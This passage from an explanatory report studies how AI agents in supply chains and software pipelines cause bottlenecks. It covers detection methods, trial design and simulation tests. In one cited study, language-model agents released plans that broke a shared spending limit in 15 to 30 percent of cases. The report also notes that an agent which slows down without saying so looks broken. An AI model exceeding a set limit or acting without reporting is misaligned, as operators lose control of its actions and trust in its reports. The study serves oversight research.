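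An agent with the right objective can still raise the total cost. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, told agents to minimize the cost of the whole supply chain. A typhoon then had a 50 percent chance of closing the port that supplied the importer. A closure would hold up 12 units, so the expected shortage was 6. The agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a simple policy that covered the expected shortage. Most stocked up even at the retailer and wholesaler, which the port didn't supply directly.

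The warning raised the chain's average cost for all four models Joo and colleagues tested, although the increase was statistically significant for only two. The same warning lowered costs slightly under the best simple policy. Changing how these agents were scored would not have helped, because they were already scored on the right outcome and misjudged how to achieve it.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) scored each of four companies run by AI agents on its own profit. Each agent could see only its own company's stock and cash, though the agents could post messages to one another. Amar tested three small models, with and without a fire at the supplier's plant. In five of the six combinations, the whole chain earned less than it did under two simple ordering rules. One rule, ordering exactly what the customer had just ordered, caused almost no swings in normal conditions. With the AI agents, the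 supplier's orders varied 13 to 179 times as much as customer demand, mainly because the agents ordered nothing for several periods and then a large batch.

Customers hardly noticed, since the retailers filled at least 94 percent of demand in every game. But the chain earned less, much as net value fell in the congestion example while throughput rose. The size of the swings is uncertain because when Amar ran one model twice under identical conditions, the swings at one company differed by a factor of 17. The agents had both a local score and a limited view, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

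A simple restriction on an agent can help without changing how it is scored or giving it more information. Long and colleagues gave each untrained agent a spending limit, which stopped it from placing huge orders when stock ran out. For Qwen-3 4B, the limit cut the chain's average cost by 22 percent, a little over half the saving from retraining, and halved the variation between runs. A limit set too high won't prevent panic orders, and one set too low can keep an agent from responding to a real rise in demand.

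## How an agent could detect a bottleneck it is causing

Before an agent can hold back or ask for help, it has to find out that a later stage is having trouble with its work. It needs at least four figures: its own output, the length of the queue in front of the next stage, the share of its work that is sent back, and the number of finished items leaving the pipeline. No single figure is enough, since a growing review queue, for example, could mean that the agent submits too much or that two reviewers are on vacation.

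| Agent's output | Next queue | Share returned | Finished items | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady | Steady | Up | The gain is reaching the end of the pipeline | Carry on |
| Up | Growing | Steady | Flat | The next stage is the bottleneck | Slow to its rate |
| Up | Growing | Up | Flat or down | Rework is using up the reviewers' time | Improve the drafts before sending more |
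| Up | Growing | Steady | Down | The extra work takes capacity away from the bottleneck | Cut output now and report it |
| Up | Steady | Steady | Flat | The bottleneck is further downstream | Look at the later queues |
| Up | Steady | Down | Up | Better drafts, or reviewers who check less | Look at review comments and later defects |
| Steady, with tasks waiting | Usually empty | Steady | Rise and fall with the agent's output | The agent's own stage is the bottleneck | Speed up |

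The last row is there because an agent that has learned to watch for queues might slow down when it shouldn't. In the hypothetical software team, writing was the bottleneck before the agent arrived, and speeding it up helped. An agent working at the bottleneck has tasks waiting for it and almost no queue at the next step. If no tasks are waiting for the agent either, the limit is probably demand, and more speed won't help.

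### Reading the queue

The easiest method is to count the changes waiting for review at the same time each day. The queue grows by arrivals minus departures, so the agent can find the source of the growth by comparing both with their usual levels. Suppose the queue grew by 12 in two days. If the agent submitted 32 changes and the reviewers handled their usual 20, the agent's speed is the cause. If the agent submitted its usual 20 and the reviewers handled only 8, a reviewer is probably absent. Submitting fewer changes would shorten the queue in both cases, even though the agent caused the growth only in the first.

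The agent should also track how long open changes have been waiting, because the average wait for completed reviews leaves out changes nobody has reached. If reviewers take the newest changes first, they might complete 100 reviews in two weeks with an average wait of about a day, while 20 other changes have been waiting for ten days.

### Which stages are waiting

A stage that is waiting for another one can't be the bottleneck at that moment. AllAboutLean's *Mathematically Accurate Bottleneck Detection 1* distinguishes two kinds of waiting. A starved stage has nothing to work on, so the bottleneck is probably upstream of it. A blocked stage has finished an item but can't pass it on, so the bottleneck is probably downstream. If a cap on open changes forces the agent to pause while the release engineers wait for approved changes, the bottleneck is between them, in review. Without a cap, the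 agent is never blocked, so the release engineers' wait is the only evidence left.

When the bottleneck keeps moving, an average over the month can hide it. Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2002), in *Shifting Bottleneck Detection*, developed a method for this at a Toyota research laboratory. It is called the active-period method, and it works as follows:

1. Sort the possible states of each stage into active and inactive. A stage is active whenever it might be keeping others waiting, which includes repairs and tool changes as well as work. It is inactive when it is starved or blocked.
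2. For any given moment, find the stages that are active and measure how long each one's active period lasts without interruption.
3. The stage with the longest active period is the bottleneck at that moment.
4. When its period ends, the stage with the longest active period at that point takes over. While the two periods overlap, the bottleneck is shifting from one to the other.
5. Over a longer time, add up how often each stage was the sole bottleneck or part of a shift.

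Suppose reviewers work without a pause from 9:00 to 15:00, and release engineers from 13:00 to 18:00. Both are active at 14:00, but review is the bottleneck because its active period lasts six hours and release's lasts five. Review is the sole bottleneck until 13:00, the bottleneck shifts from review to release between 13:00 and 15:00, and release is the sole bottleneck after that. An agent applying the method live at 14:00 would know only that review had been active for five hours and release for one. It would still identify review as the bottleneck, but it may have to revise such answers later.

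Roser and colleagues tested the method on a simulated line of four machines, three of them busy 80 percent of the time and one busy 88 percent. The busiest machine was a sole or shifting bottleneck 62 percent of the time, and each of the others was one 22 to 33 percent of the time. Comparing utilization would have identified the same machine but not shown how often the others held up the line. They also note that queue lengths mislead when a stage has little room for a queue, or when so much work enters that every queue in front of the bottleneck is full.

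In AllAboutLean's example of eight processes that each took about five minutes per part, the bottleneck ran for about 15,000 minutes on average between waits, while the others ran for only one or two parts.

*Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) criticizes the method for relying on a single measure and ignoring queues and variability. This matters especially for an AI agent with an endless list of tasks and no cap on its output. Such an agent never waits, so its active period never ends, and the method could identify it as the bottleneck while 100 of its changes wait for review. But Roser and colleagues count a stage as active only if it might keep others waiting, and an agent with 100 changes in the next queue isn't doing that. Its operator should therefore count it as inactive whenever the next stage has plenty to do.

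The method shows where the bottleneck is, but not what causes it. AllAboutLean counts a process as active even while it makes defective parts. So reviewers who spend all day on bad drafts would show up as the bottleneck, although the problem needs fixing before the drafts reach them.

### What the logs have to contain

| Method | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| Growth of the queue | When items join and leave it |
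| Age of the queue | The same, with an identifier for each item |
| Starved and blocked stages | When each stage waits, and what it is waiting for |
| Active periods | When each stage starts and stops waiting |
| Share returned | The outcome of every review, with an identifier for each item |

Most of these records already exist as event logs, in which each row gives an item, a step and a time. Process mining is a family of methods for reconstructing a process from such logs. The software groups the rows by item, sorts them by time and works out the path that each item took. For example, one change might have these entries:

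| Change | Event | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Submitted | Monday 10:00 |
| 41 | Reviewer asks for corrections | Wednesday 11:00 |
| 41 | Resubmitted | Wednesday 12:00 |
| 41 | Approved | Thursday 15:00 |
| 41 | Released | Friday 9:00 |

The change came back once, spent 76 hours with the reviewers over two passes, and then waited 18 hours for release. With a few thousand such histories, the software can calculate the return rate, the number of changes in each queue on any date, and the age of the oldest. It can't determine when a reviewer began reading, because the log doesn't record it. It also can't easily distinguish a reviewer who has nothing to review from one who is busy writing code. Queues and returns are therefore much easier to recover from software logs than periods of active work.

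Machines leave better records. In the University of Michigan's automated battery laboratory, the software that Yang and colleagues designed keeps a central record of each device, including whether it is available or in use. An agent could calculate active periods from the status changes, although "available" doesn't distinguish a starved device from a blocked one.

### Slowing down on purpose

An agent can also work more slowly for a while and check whether finished work falls. Suppose the agent in the hypothetical team drops from 16 changes a day to 12. If releases stay at 10, the extra four changes a day were adding nothing. If releases rise, the extra changes had been slowing the reviewers down. If releases fall, the faster pace was useful and the agent should return to it.

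A long review queue can hide the fact that an agent has cut its output too far. If 60 changes are waiting and the agent drops to 8 a day, the reviewers can still finish 10 a day for 30 working days before the queue runs out and releases fall to 8. The agent should start with a short queue, or track the queue as well as releases. If the queue shrinks by two changes a day, the agent is working more slowly than the reviewers.

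The experiment delays almost no releases if the agent has been producing too much, but if the agent is the bottleneck, each change it holds back means one fewer release.

### Imitating a faster stage

Programmers can run the opposite experiment with *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015), a tool that predicts how much faster a program would run if one part of it were faster. Ordinary profilers, which report where a program spends its time, can't do this. In the paper's example, a program runs two functions in parallel, one taking 6.7 seconds and the other 6.4. A profiler attributes slightly more than half of the time to the first, but removing that function completely would shorten the run by only 4.5 percent, because the program would still have to wait for the second.

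Coz simulates speeding up a line of code by slowing everything else. Each time the line runs, Coz briefly pauses all the other threads, which are the parts of the program that run at the same time. This has the same relative effect as speeding up the line. Coz then subtracts the pauses from the total time.

The same trick would have worked on the software team before it had an agent, when it could write 8 changes a day, review 10 and release 12. To imitate doubling the writing speed, the team would have kept writing at 8 and halved reviewing and releasing to 5 and 6, so it would have finished 5 changes a day. Doubling that to correct for the slowdown gives 10, which is what the team achieved once the agent was writing 16. In practice, no manager would give up three releases a day for such a test, and reviewers can't work at exactly half speed. A simulation of the team could speed up writing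 directly instead.

Coz counts how often the program reaches a "progress point", such as the completion of a transaction, so its predictions concern finished work. Curtsinger and Berger used it on an image-search program with a six-stage pipeline. It showed that one of the four main stages didn't limit throughput, so they moved most of that stage's threads to the other three. The program ran 21 percent faster with the same number of threads. A conventional profiler's output was virtually the same before and after the change.

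Coz also finds lines that would slow the program down if they ran faster, because they would get in the way of more important work. Curtsinger and Berger call this surprisingly common, and fixing it made three programs 9 to 68 percent faster. In the SQLite database, Coz predicted that speeding up three small functions would help at first but slow the program once the speedup passed about 25 percent. A coding agent would produce the same pattern if its extra changes increased releases at first but then overloaded the reviewers.

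Three features of Coz's design would also improve an agent's slowdown experiment. Coz chooses the size of each speedup at random, so that a trend in the program isn't mistaken for an effect of the speedup. It runs half of its experiments with no speedup, as a baseline, and pauses between experiments so that the effects of one don't carry over into the next. An agent could pick its slow weeks at random, use an equal number of normal weeks for comparison, and ignore the first days after each switch. The ignored period must last at least one cycle time, because the changes that leave the pipeline during it entered under the old rate.

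### How long detection takes

Finished items are the most important figure and one of the slowest to show a change. If the daily counts vary as randomly as the arrivals in the simple queue, the number of days needed to tell an average of *a* finished items from an average of *b* is

days in each condition = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

The sum *a + b* appears because the variance of such a count equals its average. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent and 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 10 finished items a day from 9 takes 7.85 × 19 = 149 days in each condition, or 298 working days in all.

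A queue that receives 12 changes a day and loses 10 grows by 2 a day on average, with a daily variance of 12 + 10 = 22. After 22 days it has typically grown by 44, which is twice the standard deviation of √(22 × 22) = 22 and about enough to distinguish the growth from noise. This standard is looser than the one for output, because a queue with this trend will have grown by less than 44 about half of the time. An 80 percent chance of detection takes 7.85 × 22 / 2² = 43 days. The agent needs no second condition, since a stable queue has a trend of zero.

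| What changes | Days needed for an 80 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Finished items fall from 10 to 9 a day | 149 in each condition |
| Finished items fall from 10 to 8 a day | 35 in each condition |
| Finished items fall from 10 to 7 a day | 15 in each condition |
| The queue gains 1 item a day | 165 |
| The queue gains 2 items a day | 43 |
| The queue gains 6 items a day | 6 |

An agent can detect a bottleneck earlier from queue length than from output, mainly because all of the excess work ends up in the queue, while output may not change at all. If the agent writes 16 changes a day for reviewers who can handle 10, it can detect the overload from the queue in about six days, while releases stay at 10 a day. A very slight overload takes months to detect from either measure.

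The return rate can also give an earlier warning than output. Distinguishing a return rate of 13 percent from one of 25 percent takes about 164 reviews in each condition, or 16 days at 10 reviews a day. Detecting the resulting fall in finished work, from 8.7 to 7.5 changes a day, takes about 88 days in each condition if the number of reviews also varies at random.

These times hold only if the agent fixes the length of the test in advance. An agent that repeats the test every morning and acts on the first positive result will have a false alarm rate far above 5 percent. Real counts may also vary more than the formula assumes, and if their variance is twice as large, the test takes twice as long.

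An agent that suspects its own stage is the bottleneck can find out faster by cutting its output sharply. If it normally writes 8 changes a day and releases track its output, halving its output lowers releases from 8 to 4 a day. Once any backlog has cleared, detecting that drop takes only about six days at each output level. Running at half output for six days reduces the team's releases by about 24.

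### How well language models diagnose bottlenecks

*Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (Selak, Krechel and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on questions about simulated production lines, such as which process was the bottleneck. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 86 out of 100, and the smallest scored 57. About 15 percent of the test cases were never answered correctly by any model. Most of those needed only a single figure, but the models looked it up in the wrong place, and they repeatedly had trouble with amounts of rework. Rework is one of the four figures an agent needs, so the operator should specify exactly where the agent can find it.

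A correct answer in this test also may not identify what limits output. In one example, the reference answer names a process as the bottleneck of a pharmaceutical line because its utilization is 59.75 percent. If even the busiest process is idle two-fifths of the time, demand may be limiting the line, and speeding up that process might achieve nothing.

In *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (Li and Li, 2026), agents studied the event log of a simulated factory, guessed what was holding up production, and rewrote the scheduling rules to test the guess. The researchers kept a new version only if it raised the average score across repeated simulations. In the best run, the agents first noticed that transport vehicles kept running out of charge. After they fixed that, rework and unfinished products became the problem, so they gave priority to clearing the later stages. This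 went too far and risked leaving the earlier stations short of material, so they rebalanced the rules. The score rose from 62.5 to 78.6 out of 100.

In that run, agents followed a bottleneck as it moved, but the evidence that the logs helped is modest. Without them, the average final score fell from 77.5 to 76.2 for the stronger of two models and from 72.8 to 69.3 for the weaker, and the results of individual runs overlapped. Vehicle efficiency also made up 30 percent of the score, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more finished products.

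An agent can misdiagnose a bottleneck because it stops looking too soon. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that an agent investigating faults in computer systems often didn't examine all the files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. A coding agent with that habit might find a slow test server, blame it for the delay and never check its own submissions.

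An agent could also build a simulation of its pipeline and try out different speeds in it. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) found that an agent built valid factory models in 93 of 108 attempts, taking about two minutes each. In all 15 failures, the model ran normally but gave wrong answers, and only comparison with reference models exposed all of them. A software team has no reference model of itself, but it can check whether the simulation reproduces last month's releases and queues before trusting its predictions. Models built by experts need the same check, since agents found a mistake in a published one.

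Research on agents that do process mining is at an early stage. *PMAx* (Antonov et al., 2026) notes that practitioners are interested but worry about invented findings and want outputs they can verify. In all of these tests, the models diagnosed somebody else's system, so the results don't show whether an agent would recognize its own work as the cause of a bottleneck.

### When the signals mislead

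Delays between stages can make an agent react too late and then too strongly. Suppose every change spends a day in automated tests before it joins the review queue, and the agent stops writing when that queue reaches 10. At 16 changes a day, about 16 more are still being tested and will join the queue anyway. Joo and colleagues note that language-model agents in the beer game, like people, make this mistake because they don't fully count what they have ordered but not yet received. The agent should count everything it has submitted that hasn't left the pipeline.

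Seasonal changes can look like effects of the agent. A team that stops releasing software over the holidays will finish less in December however fast its agent works. Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2003) say in *Comparison of Bottleneck Detection Methods for AGV Systems* that seasonal demand and new products change the load on each machine and, with it, the bottleneck. Comparing December with the previous December helps if little else has changed. Switching the agent between fast and slow weeks at random within the same season is more reliable.

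If reviewers cope with the extra work by checking less, no queue forms and all four figures look excellent. So the agent would also need counts of silent approvals, unreviewed merges and later defects.

An agent that has no access to downstream data, for instance because it sends security reports to another organization, can still see how long its reports have been waiting. If the maintainers take reports in order and handle about 10 a week, a report that has waited six weeks joined a queue of about 60. This estimates the queue's length when the report was sent, not its current length, and maintainers who ignore the agent's reports will look the same as maintainers who are overloaded. When the agent can't tell whether it is being ignored or the maintainers are overloaded, it should ask the maintainers how many reports they want.

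Several agents can each have good grounds for blaming the others. Suppose four agents each submit four changes a day to reviewers who can handle 10. Each agent can correctly point out that the other three account for 12 of the 16. If one agent stops submitting as an experiment, releases stay at 10 and the queue still grows by two a day, so that agent may conclude that its submissions make no difference. If all four then react to the queue by halving their output, only eight changes arrive a day and the reviewers run out of work. The agents need a shared limit of 10 changes a day, or 2.5 each, and only one should experiment at a time.

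Better communication can replace some of this central control. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), agents share both their decisions and how those decisions would change if conditions changed. In a beer game where customer demand suddenly doubled, this lowered total supply chain cost by 41.8 percent compared with agents exchanging ordinary messages. Orders settled within three or four rounds instead of more than ten. Coding agents could similarly announce how much each would hold back at a given queue length, so they don't all slow down at once.

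### What the agent should do, and who should decide

An agent that detects a bottleneck should always report it, even if it also acts to relieve it. An agent that slows down without saying so looks the same as one that has broken down, and its operator might respond by adding another agent.

A useful bottleneck report is specific. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), a benchmark for agents that look for problems without being asked, gives no credit for finding a bottleneck unless the agent correctly names who is blocked, in which system and why. An agent that answers "system issues" gets no credit if the cause is that a particular person removed someone's access. A coding agent might report that the review queue has grown from 20 to 44 changes in four days, and that in that time it submitted 64 changes while the reviewers handled their usual 40. Naming the stage is usually enough, and naming an individual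 reviewer as the bottleneck may get that person blamed for a problem the agent created.

If its operator has set a range in advance, such as 8 to 16 changes a day, the agent can reasonably submit fewer changes within that range without asking, because a cut is easy to reverse. Matching the reviewers' rate of 10 a day only stops the queue from growing. To clear the extra 24 changes, the agent could drop to 8 a day for 12 days. It should ask before it delays an urgent fix, drops a customer's request or changes the order of other people's work, since it may not know how much harm that would do.

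Whoever is responsible for finished work should decide whether to move reviewers, relax a check or accept a longer queue. An agent or manager scored on the number of changes written should not be the only judge of whether the queue is a problem.

An operator shouldn't rely on the agent to respect an important limit. In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), language-model agents released plans that broke a shared spending limit in 15 to 30 percent of cases. A system that tested every plan before release blocked all of those plans, and giving the agents the same test stopped their overspending, though not their other errors. An operator could likewise have software refuse a new change once 12 are open. Many of the agents' plans also failed a stricter recheck because they were just under the limit and left no room for uncertainty. An agent that submits exactly 10 changes a day to reviewers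 who average 10 a day also leaves no room, so random variation alone will keep lengthening the queue.

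## How to test for the pattern

A trial can help an operator decide whether to buy more agents, or a researcher find out how common the problem is. The usual trial compares people who are given an agent with people who aren't. If both groups send their work to the same reviewers, the trial can show a large gain even though the team as a whole finishes no more work than before.

### Why an ordinary trial misses it

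Suppose 10 authors each submit one change a day, and their reviewers can handle 10 changes a day. In a trial, five of the authors, picked at random, get an agent that doubles their output. The team now submits 15 changes a day, 10 of them from the treated authors. If the reviewers still handle 10 a day and take them in order of arrival, they merge about 6.7 from the treated authors and 3.3 from the others. Comparing the two groups makes it look as if the agent increases merged work by 100 percent. But the team still merges 10 changes a day, because the treated authors' 1.7 extra changes displace 1.7 from their colleagues.

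The trial also fails to detect the delay. The unreviewed pile grows by 5 changes a day, but both groups wait in the same queue, so their review times look similar.

Statisticians call it interference when giving the treatment to one participant changes the outcome for another. It can occur wherever participants compete for something scarce. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes it in trials of algorithms that control how fast computers send data, where treated and untreated traffic share a congested link.

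The size of the trial matters as well. The table shows the same team with different numbers of treated authors.

| Authors with an agent | Submitted per day | Merged per day | Merged per treated author | Merged per untreated author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 18 | 10 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.00 | – |

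Authors with an agent always merge twice as much as authors without one. When two authors pilot the agent, each merges 67 percent more than before, but once everyone has an agent, each author merges the same amount as at the start.

*Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a similar effect in health programs. In one Kenyan program, tuberculosis patients confirm every day that they have taken their medicine, and staff contact those who don't. If a trial enrolls more patients without adding staff, patients wait longer for contact and the program helps each of them less. Beyond a certain size, a larger trial is therefore less likely to detect a real benefit. The paper recommends that trials report the level of service alongside the results. A trial of coding agents should report how much work reviewers could handle and how busy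 they were.

The study by He et al. of the company that doubled its pull requests has a related limitation. It compared developers who used AI with colleagues in the same calendar month, which removes the effect of anything that affected everyone that month, such as a holiday, but would also remove a review slowdown that affected everyone. The finding that AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get through review likewise excludes any delay that all changes shared. The comparison group also shrank, with only 36 developers still working without AI after the last model release in the study.

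Operators can run a simple check for interference by looking at colleagues' output. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) did this in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* for a different reason, to check whether team deadlines explained a rise in engineers' output. They followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and found that engineers completed 40.5 percent more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it, at similar levels of coding time. Teammates' pull requests differed by only 1 to 2 percent.

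If one of the ten authors in the example submitted 40 percent more, the others would each merge about 4 percent less, so any crowding at Microsoft was probably milder than that. But the check would miss most delays. Heilman and colleagues counted each pull request in the week its author opened it if it was completed within 28 days, so a teammate's change could wait an extra two weeks and still count in full. Engineers also reviewed more of their teammates' work in weeks of heavy Copilot use, which may have offset some crowding. An operator who repeats the check should include teammates' waiting times.

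### Field trials that avoid the problem

A company can give the agent to whole teams chosen at random and compare how much each team finishes. Each team's total then includes the effect of any crowding among its authors. This works only if the teams don't share reviewers, test systems or release engineers. If they do, the company has to randomize whole pipelines, and it may have only two or three.

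The main difficulty is finding enough teams. The number needed is roughly

teams in each group = 15.7 × (spread / effect)²

The spread is the standard deviation, across teams, of the change in output over the trial. The effect is the difference that the trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting. The factor 15.7 is twice the 7.85 in the formula for detection times. If the spread is 30 percent, detecting a 10 percent change in finished work takes about 141 teams in each group, and a 20 percent change takes about 35. With five teams in each group, the company could reliably detect only changes larger than about 50 percent.

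A more elaborate version of the test also measures whether agents crowd out the work of authors without them. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied a program for young job seekers in 235 local labor markets. They first randomized the share of job seekers in each market who would be offered the program, from none to all, and then randomized who would get the offer. After eight months, participants were more likely to have a stable job, but part of this gain was a loss to job seekers outside the program, and the net benefit was very small. A company could similarly randomize the share of authors on each team who get an agent, and then which authors get one. If authors without an agent merge less on teams with more agents, as they do in the table, the agents are crowding them out. This design takes even more teams, because the company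 has to divide them among several shares.

**Switching the agent on and off.** A company with a single pipeline can give everyone the agent in some periods and nobody in others, in random order. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes how online platforms do this with a whole city. Everyone is in the same condition at any one time, so authors with the agent never compete for reviewers against authors without it.

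When a trial alternates periods with and without the agent, one period can affect the next. Suppose the hypothetical software team has its agent for two weeks and then works without it for two. The 60 changes left unreviewed at the end of the first fortnight keep the reviewers busy throughout the second, so there are 10 releases a day in both periods and the agent appears to make no difference, although it raised releases from 8 to 10. Capping open changes at 12 would let the leftovers clear within about six working days, but the trial would then measure the effect of a capped agent. Developers can also distort the results by saving suitable tasks for the days when the agent is back.

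Distinguishing 10 finished items a day from 9 takes about 149 days in each condition. If the team discards half of every period to let work carried over from the previous one clear, the trial takes nearly 600 working days, long enough for the agent to become obsolete. Ten similar teams could complete the trial in about 60 days.

Better analysis can shorten a trial. Li, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*, show that using a model of the queue can be considerably more accurate than comparing average output. One of their methods infers output from idle time:

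output = capacity × (1 − share of time idle)

If reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and are idle 20 percent of the time without the agent and 2 percent with it, output rises from 8 to 9.8 changes a day. Estimating output from idle time is most useful when reviewers are nearly always busy, because daily output then varies mainly with how long individual reviews take, and that variation doesn't affect idle time. But this method relies on reviewers working at the same speed with and without the agent, so it would miss a slowdown caused by the backlog. Idle time is also much harder to record for people than for machines such as centrifuges.

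Li and colleagues also show how to estimate the effect on the whole system while randomizing individual customers, as an ordinary trial does. But the estimate depends on an accurate model of the queue, so it is risky when nobody knows how reviewers respond to overload.

**Staggered adoption across firms.** Chen and Stratton's study is the main example. This design measures the burden on colleagues without taking a tool away from anyone. That helps because, as Heilman and colleagues point out, engineers who lose a familiar tool may switch to another, and a trial would then measure the effect of losing the tool rather than the benefit of having it.

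This comparison is weakened by firms choosing when to adopt, and even Chen and Stratton's 718 firms weren't enough to estimate the effect on finished work precisely. Firms without agents are also becoming scarce. Comparing with the previous year, as Demirer and colleagues do, avoids the shortage and keeps the new users' agents from crowding the comparison group. But anything else that changed between the two years can look like an effect of AI.

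A large company can combine these designs by giving its teams the agent in random order. The timing then doesn't depend on how well each team is doing, and every team eventually gets the agent. Any trial should measure how much finished work is accepted and how many defects appear later.

### A simulation test for agents

Field trials can show that a pipeline has slowed down, but they can't easily show whether the agent was following a narrow score or couldn't see the queue. In a simulation, testers can change the score and the agent's view of the queue separately, and repeat the test hundreds of times.

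The test pipeline has four stages: writing, review, testing and release. An agent runs the first stage for 60 simulated working days. Each morning it decides how many changes to submit and how carefully to check them first, and it can send its operator a message at any time. The testers vary three conditions:

- **The score.** The agent's instructions tell it to maximize either the changes it submits or the changes that the pipeline releases.
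- **The view.** The agent either has a tool that shows the later queues or has no such tool.
- **The bottleneck.** This is writing, review, testing or release.

That makes 16 combinations. The simulation also needs some way for excess work to do damage, because in a simple pipeline a faster first stage can only cause delay. Suppose that reviewers complete one review fewer per day for every 20 changes in the queue, down to a minimum of five a day. Without random variation, three fixed policies would give these results:

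| Policy | Released in 60 days when review is the bottleneck | Released in 60 days when writing is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Always work at full speed | about 340 | 480 |
| Always work at half speed | 480 | 240 |
| Match the slowest later stage, if possible | 600 | 480 |

In the middle column, the agent can write 16 changes a day and the reviewers can initially handle 10. In the last column, the agent can write only 8 and every later stage can handle at least 10. A test that included only the middle column's case would favor an agent that always holds back over one that always works at full speed. When the test includes both cases, an agent has to find the bottleneck to do well.

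Five records would show how an agent got its result:

| Record | Good result when a later stage is the bottleneck | Good result when writing is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the local score | Stops rising at the later stage's rate | Rises to the agent's full capacity |
| Finished items | Close to the best possible | Close to the best possible |
| Age of the oldest waiting change | Stays steady | Stays low |
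| Whether the agent looked at later stages | Yes, before increasing its output | Yes |
| Whether it reported a conflict unasked | Yes | No, because there is none |

The last record applies mainly to agents scored on submissions, because their instructions conflict with what is best for the pipeline when a later stage is the bottleneck. Testers shouldn't mention queues or conflicts in the prompt, since that would show only whether the agent can answer a question about them. If the agent can't see the queues, asking the operator for the figures should count as checking them.

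Comparing the conditions helps identify the cause. If an agent overloads reviewers only when testers score it on submissions, it is responding to the score. If it overloads them whether it is scored on submissions or releases, but stops once it can see the queues, it lacked information. If it still overloads them when it can see the queues and is scored on releases, it is probably misreading the pipeline.

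Language-model agents can behave very differently in repeated runs of the same supply-chain game, so a few runs per condition aren't enough. Testers need about 90 runs per condition, or 1,440 for all 16, to distinguish an agent that reports the conflict half the time from one that reports it 70 percent of the time. They can reduce noise in the other records by using the same sequence of absences and difficult reviews in every condition.

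### Existing environments that researchers could adapt

Factory simulators come closest to what this test needs. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) presents a simulated electronics factory that lets researchers change what agents can see and how they divide the work while everything else stays the same. The software generates all random events before a run starts, so the agents' decisions can't alter them. Researchers can also return to any period of a finished run and continue with a different decision. For example, they could let an agent overproduce for 20 days, go back to day 10, impose a cap and compare the outcomes.

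The effect of visibility may differ between agents. In one example, advance notice of a chip shortage raised profit by about 212 under one planning method and by about 847 under another. The simulator scores profit, so researchers would need to add a local score. Testers would also have to prevent agents from reading the scenario files or finished runs of the same scenario, because the simulator doesn't.

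Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's open-source simulator already has a line of four machines. Space between the machines is limited, which would keep the agent from overproducing, so testers would have to remove the limit after the first stage. In the published experiments, agents built the models but did not run a stage.

The beer game also has four stages, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) has language models play it with and without information about the other companies' stock, in 11 groups for each version. But no stage in the standard game has limited capacity, so there is no bottleneck to find. Poor results are also hard to interpret, because an agent that does badly may be undercounting its outstanding orders rather than ignoring its effect on others. Joo and colleagues recount that when Croson and Donohue told human players how demand would vary and removed the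 other operational causes of large swings in orders, the swings persisted, partly because players undercounted their outstanding orders.

Traffic simulators do have bottlenecks. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports that a trained signal cut the average delay at one junction by 46.3 percent compared with fixed timings, but notes that this may move congestion to neighboring junctions. Simulating a network of junctions would show whether it does. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates seven junctions in Atlanta and scores each signal only on the delay at its own junction. In *CoLLMLight* (2025), language-model agents can see traffic at neighboring junctions and aim to improve the whole network. These two studies cover local and network-wide scoring, but they don't compare them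 under the same conditions. Traffic also differs from coding work because signals can't create cars the way a coding agent can create any number of changes, and cars don't come back for rework.

Laboratory digital twins, which are simulated copies of real laboratories, mostly reproduce how the equipment moves and works. In *MATTERIX*, Darvish, Sohal and colleagues (2026) simulate robots, liquids, heat and simple reactions. When they transferred tasks to real equipment, a robot placed a beaker correctly in 9 of 12 attempts and poured water successfully in 9 of 10. They mention throughput only as a subject for future work. The twin in *Self-Building Labs* (2026), which an agent builds from photographs, is also used to check whether a procedure will work. Neither twin is designed to test several experiments competing for the same machine. Liu and colleagues' simulated instrument has a queue,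 and testers can set its capacity, but it covers only one stage.

A real laboratory test may be easier to adapt. In *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023), robots mixed four dyes until the result matched a target color. Working on one sample at a time, they made 128 colors in 8 hours and 12 minutes, about four minutes per color. Larger batches were faster but generally gave worse matches, so a planner scored on time per color would learn to accept worse matches.

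The original experiment had only one planner, so it had no other planner to delay. Researchers could add a second planner that shares the same liquid-handling machine. Mixing took 5 hours and 10 minutes of the original run on that machine. Two such runs at once would need 10 hours and 20 minutes on it, so at least one planner would finish 26 percent later than it would alone. Researchers could score each planner on its own match and see whether either one gives up machine time when the other needs it more.

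### Whether the results carry over

The number of finished items in a simulation depends on assumptions about the later stages. For example, a programmer might decide that simulated reviewers complete one fewer review a day for every 20 changes waiting. Real reviewers might instead skim, complain to the agent's operator or stop reviewing. A laboratory simulation can also get its timing wrong. In Darvish and colleagues' test, a reaction ran faster in the simulation than in reality, so a schedule based on the simulation would leave too little time.

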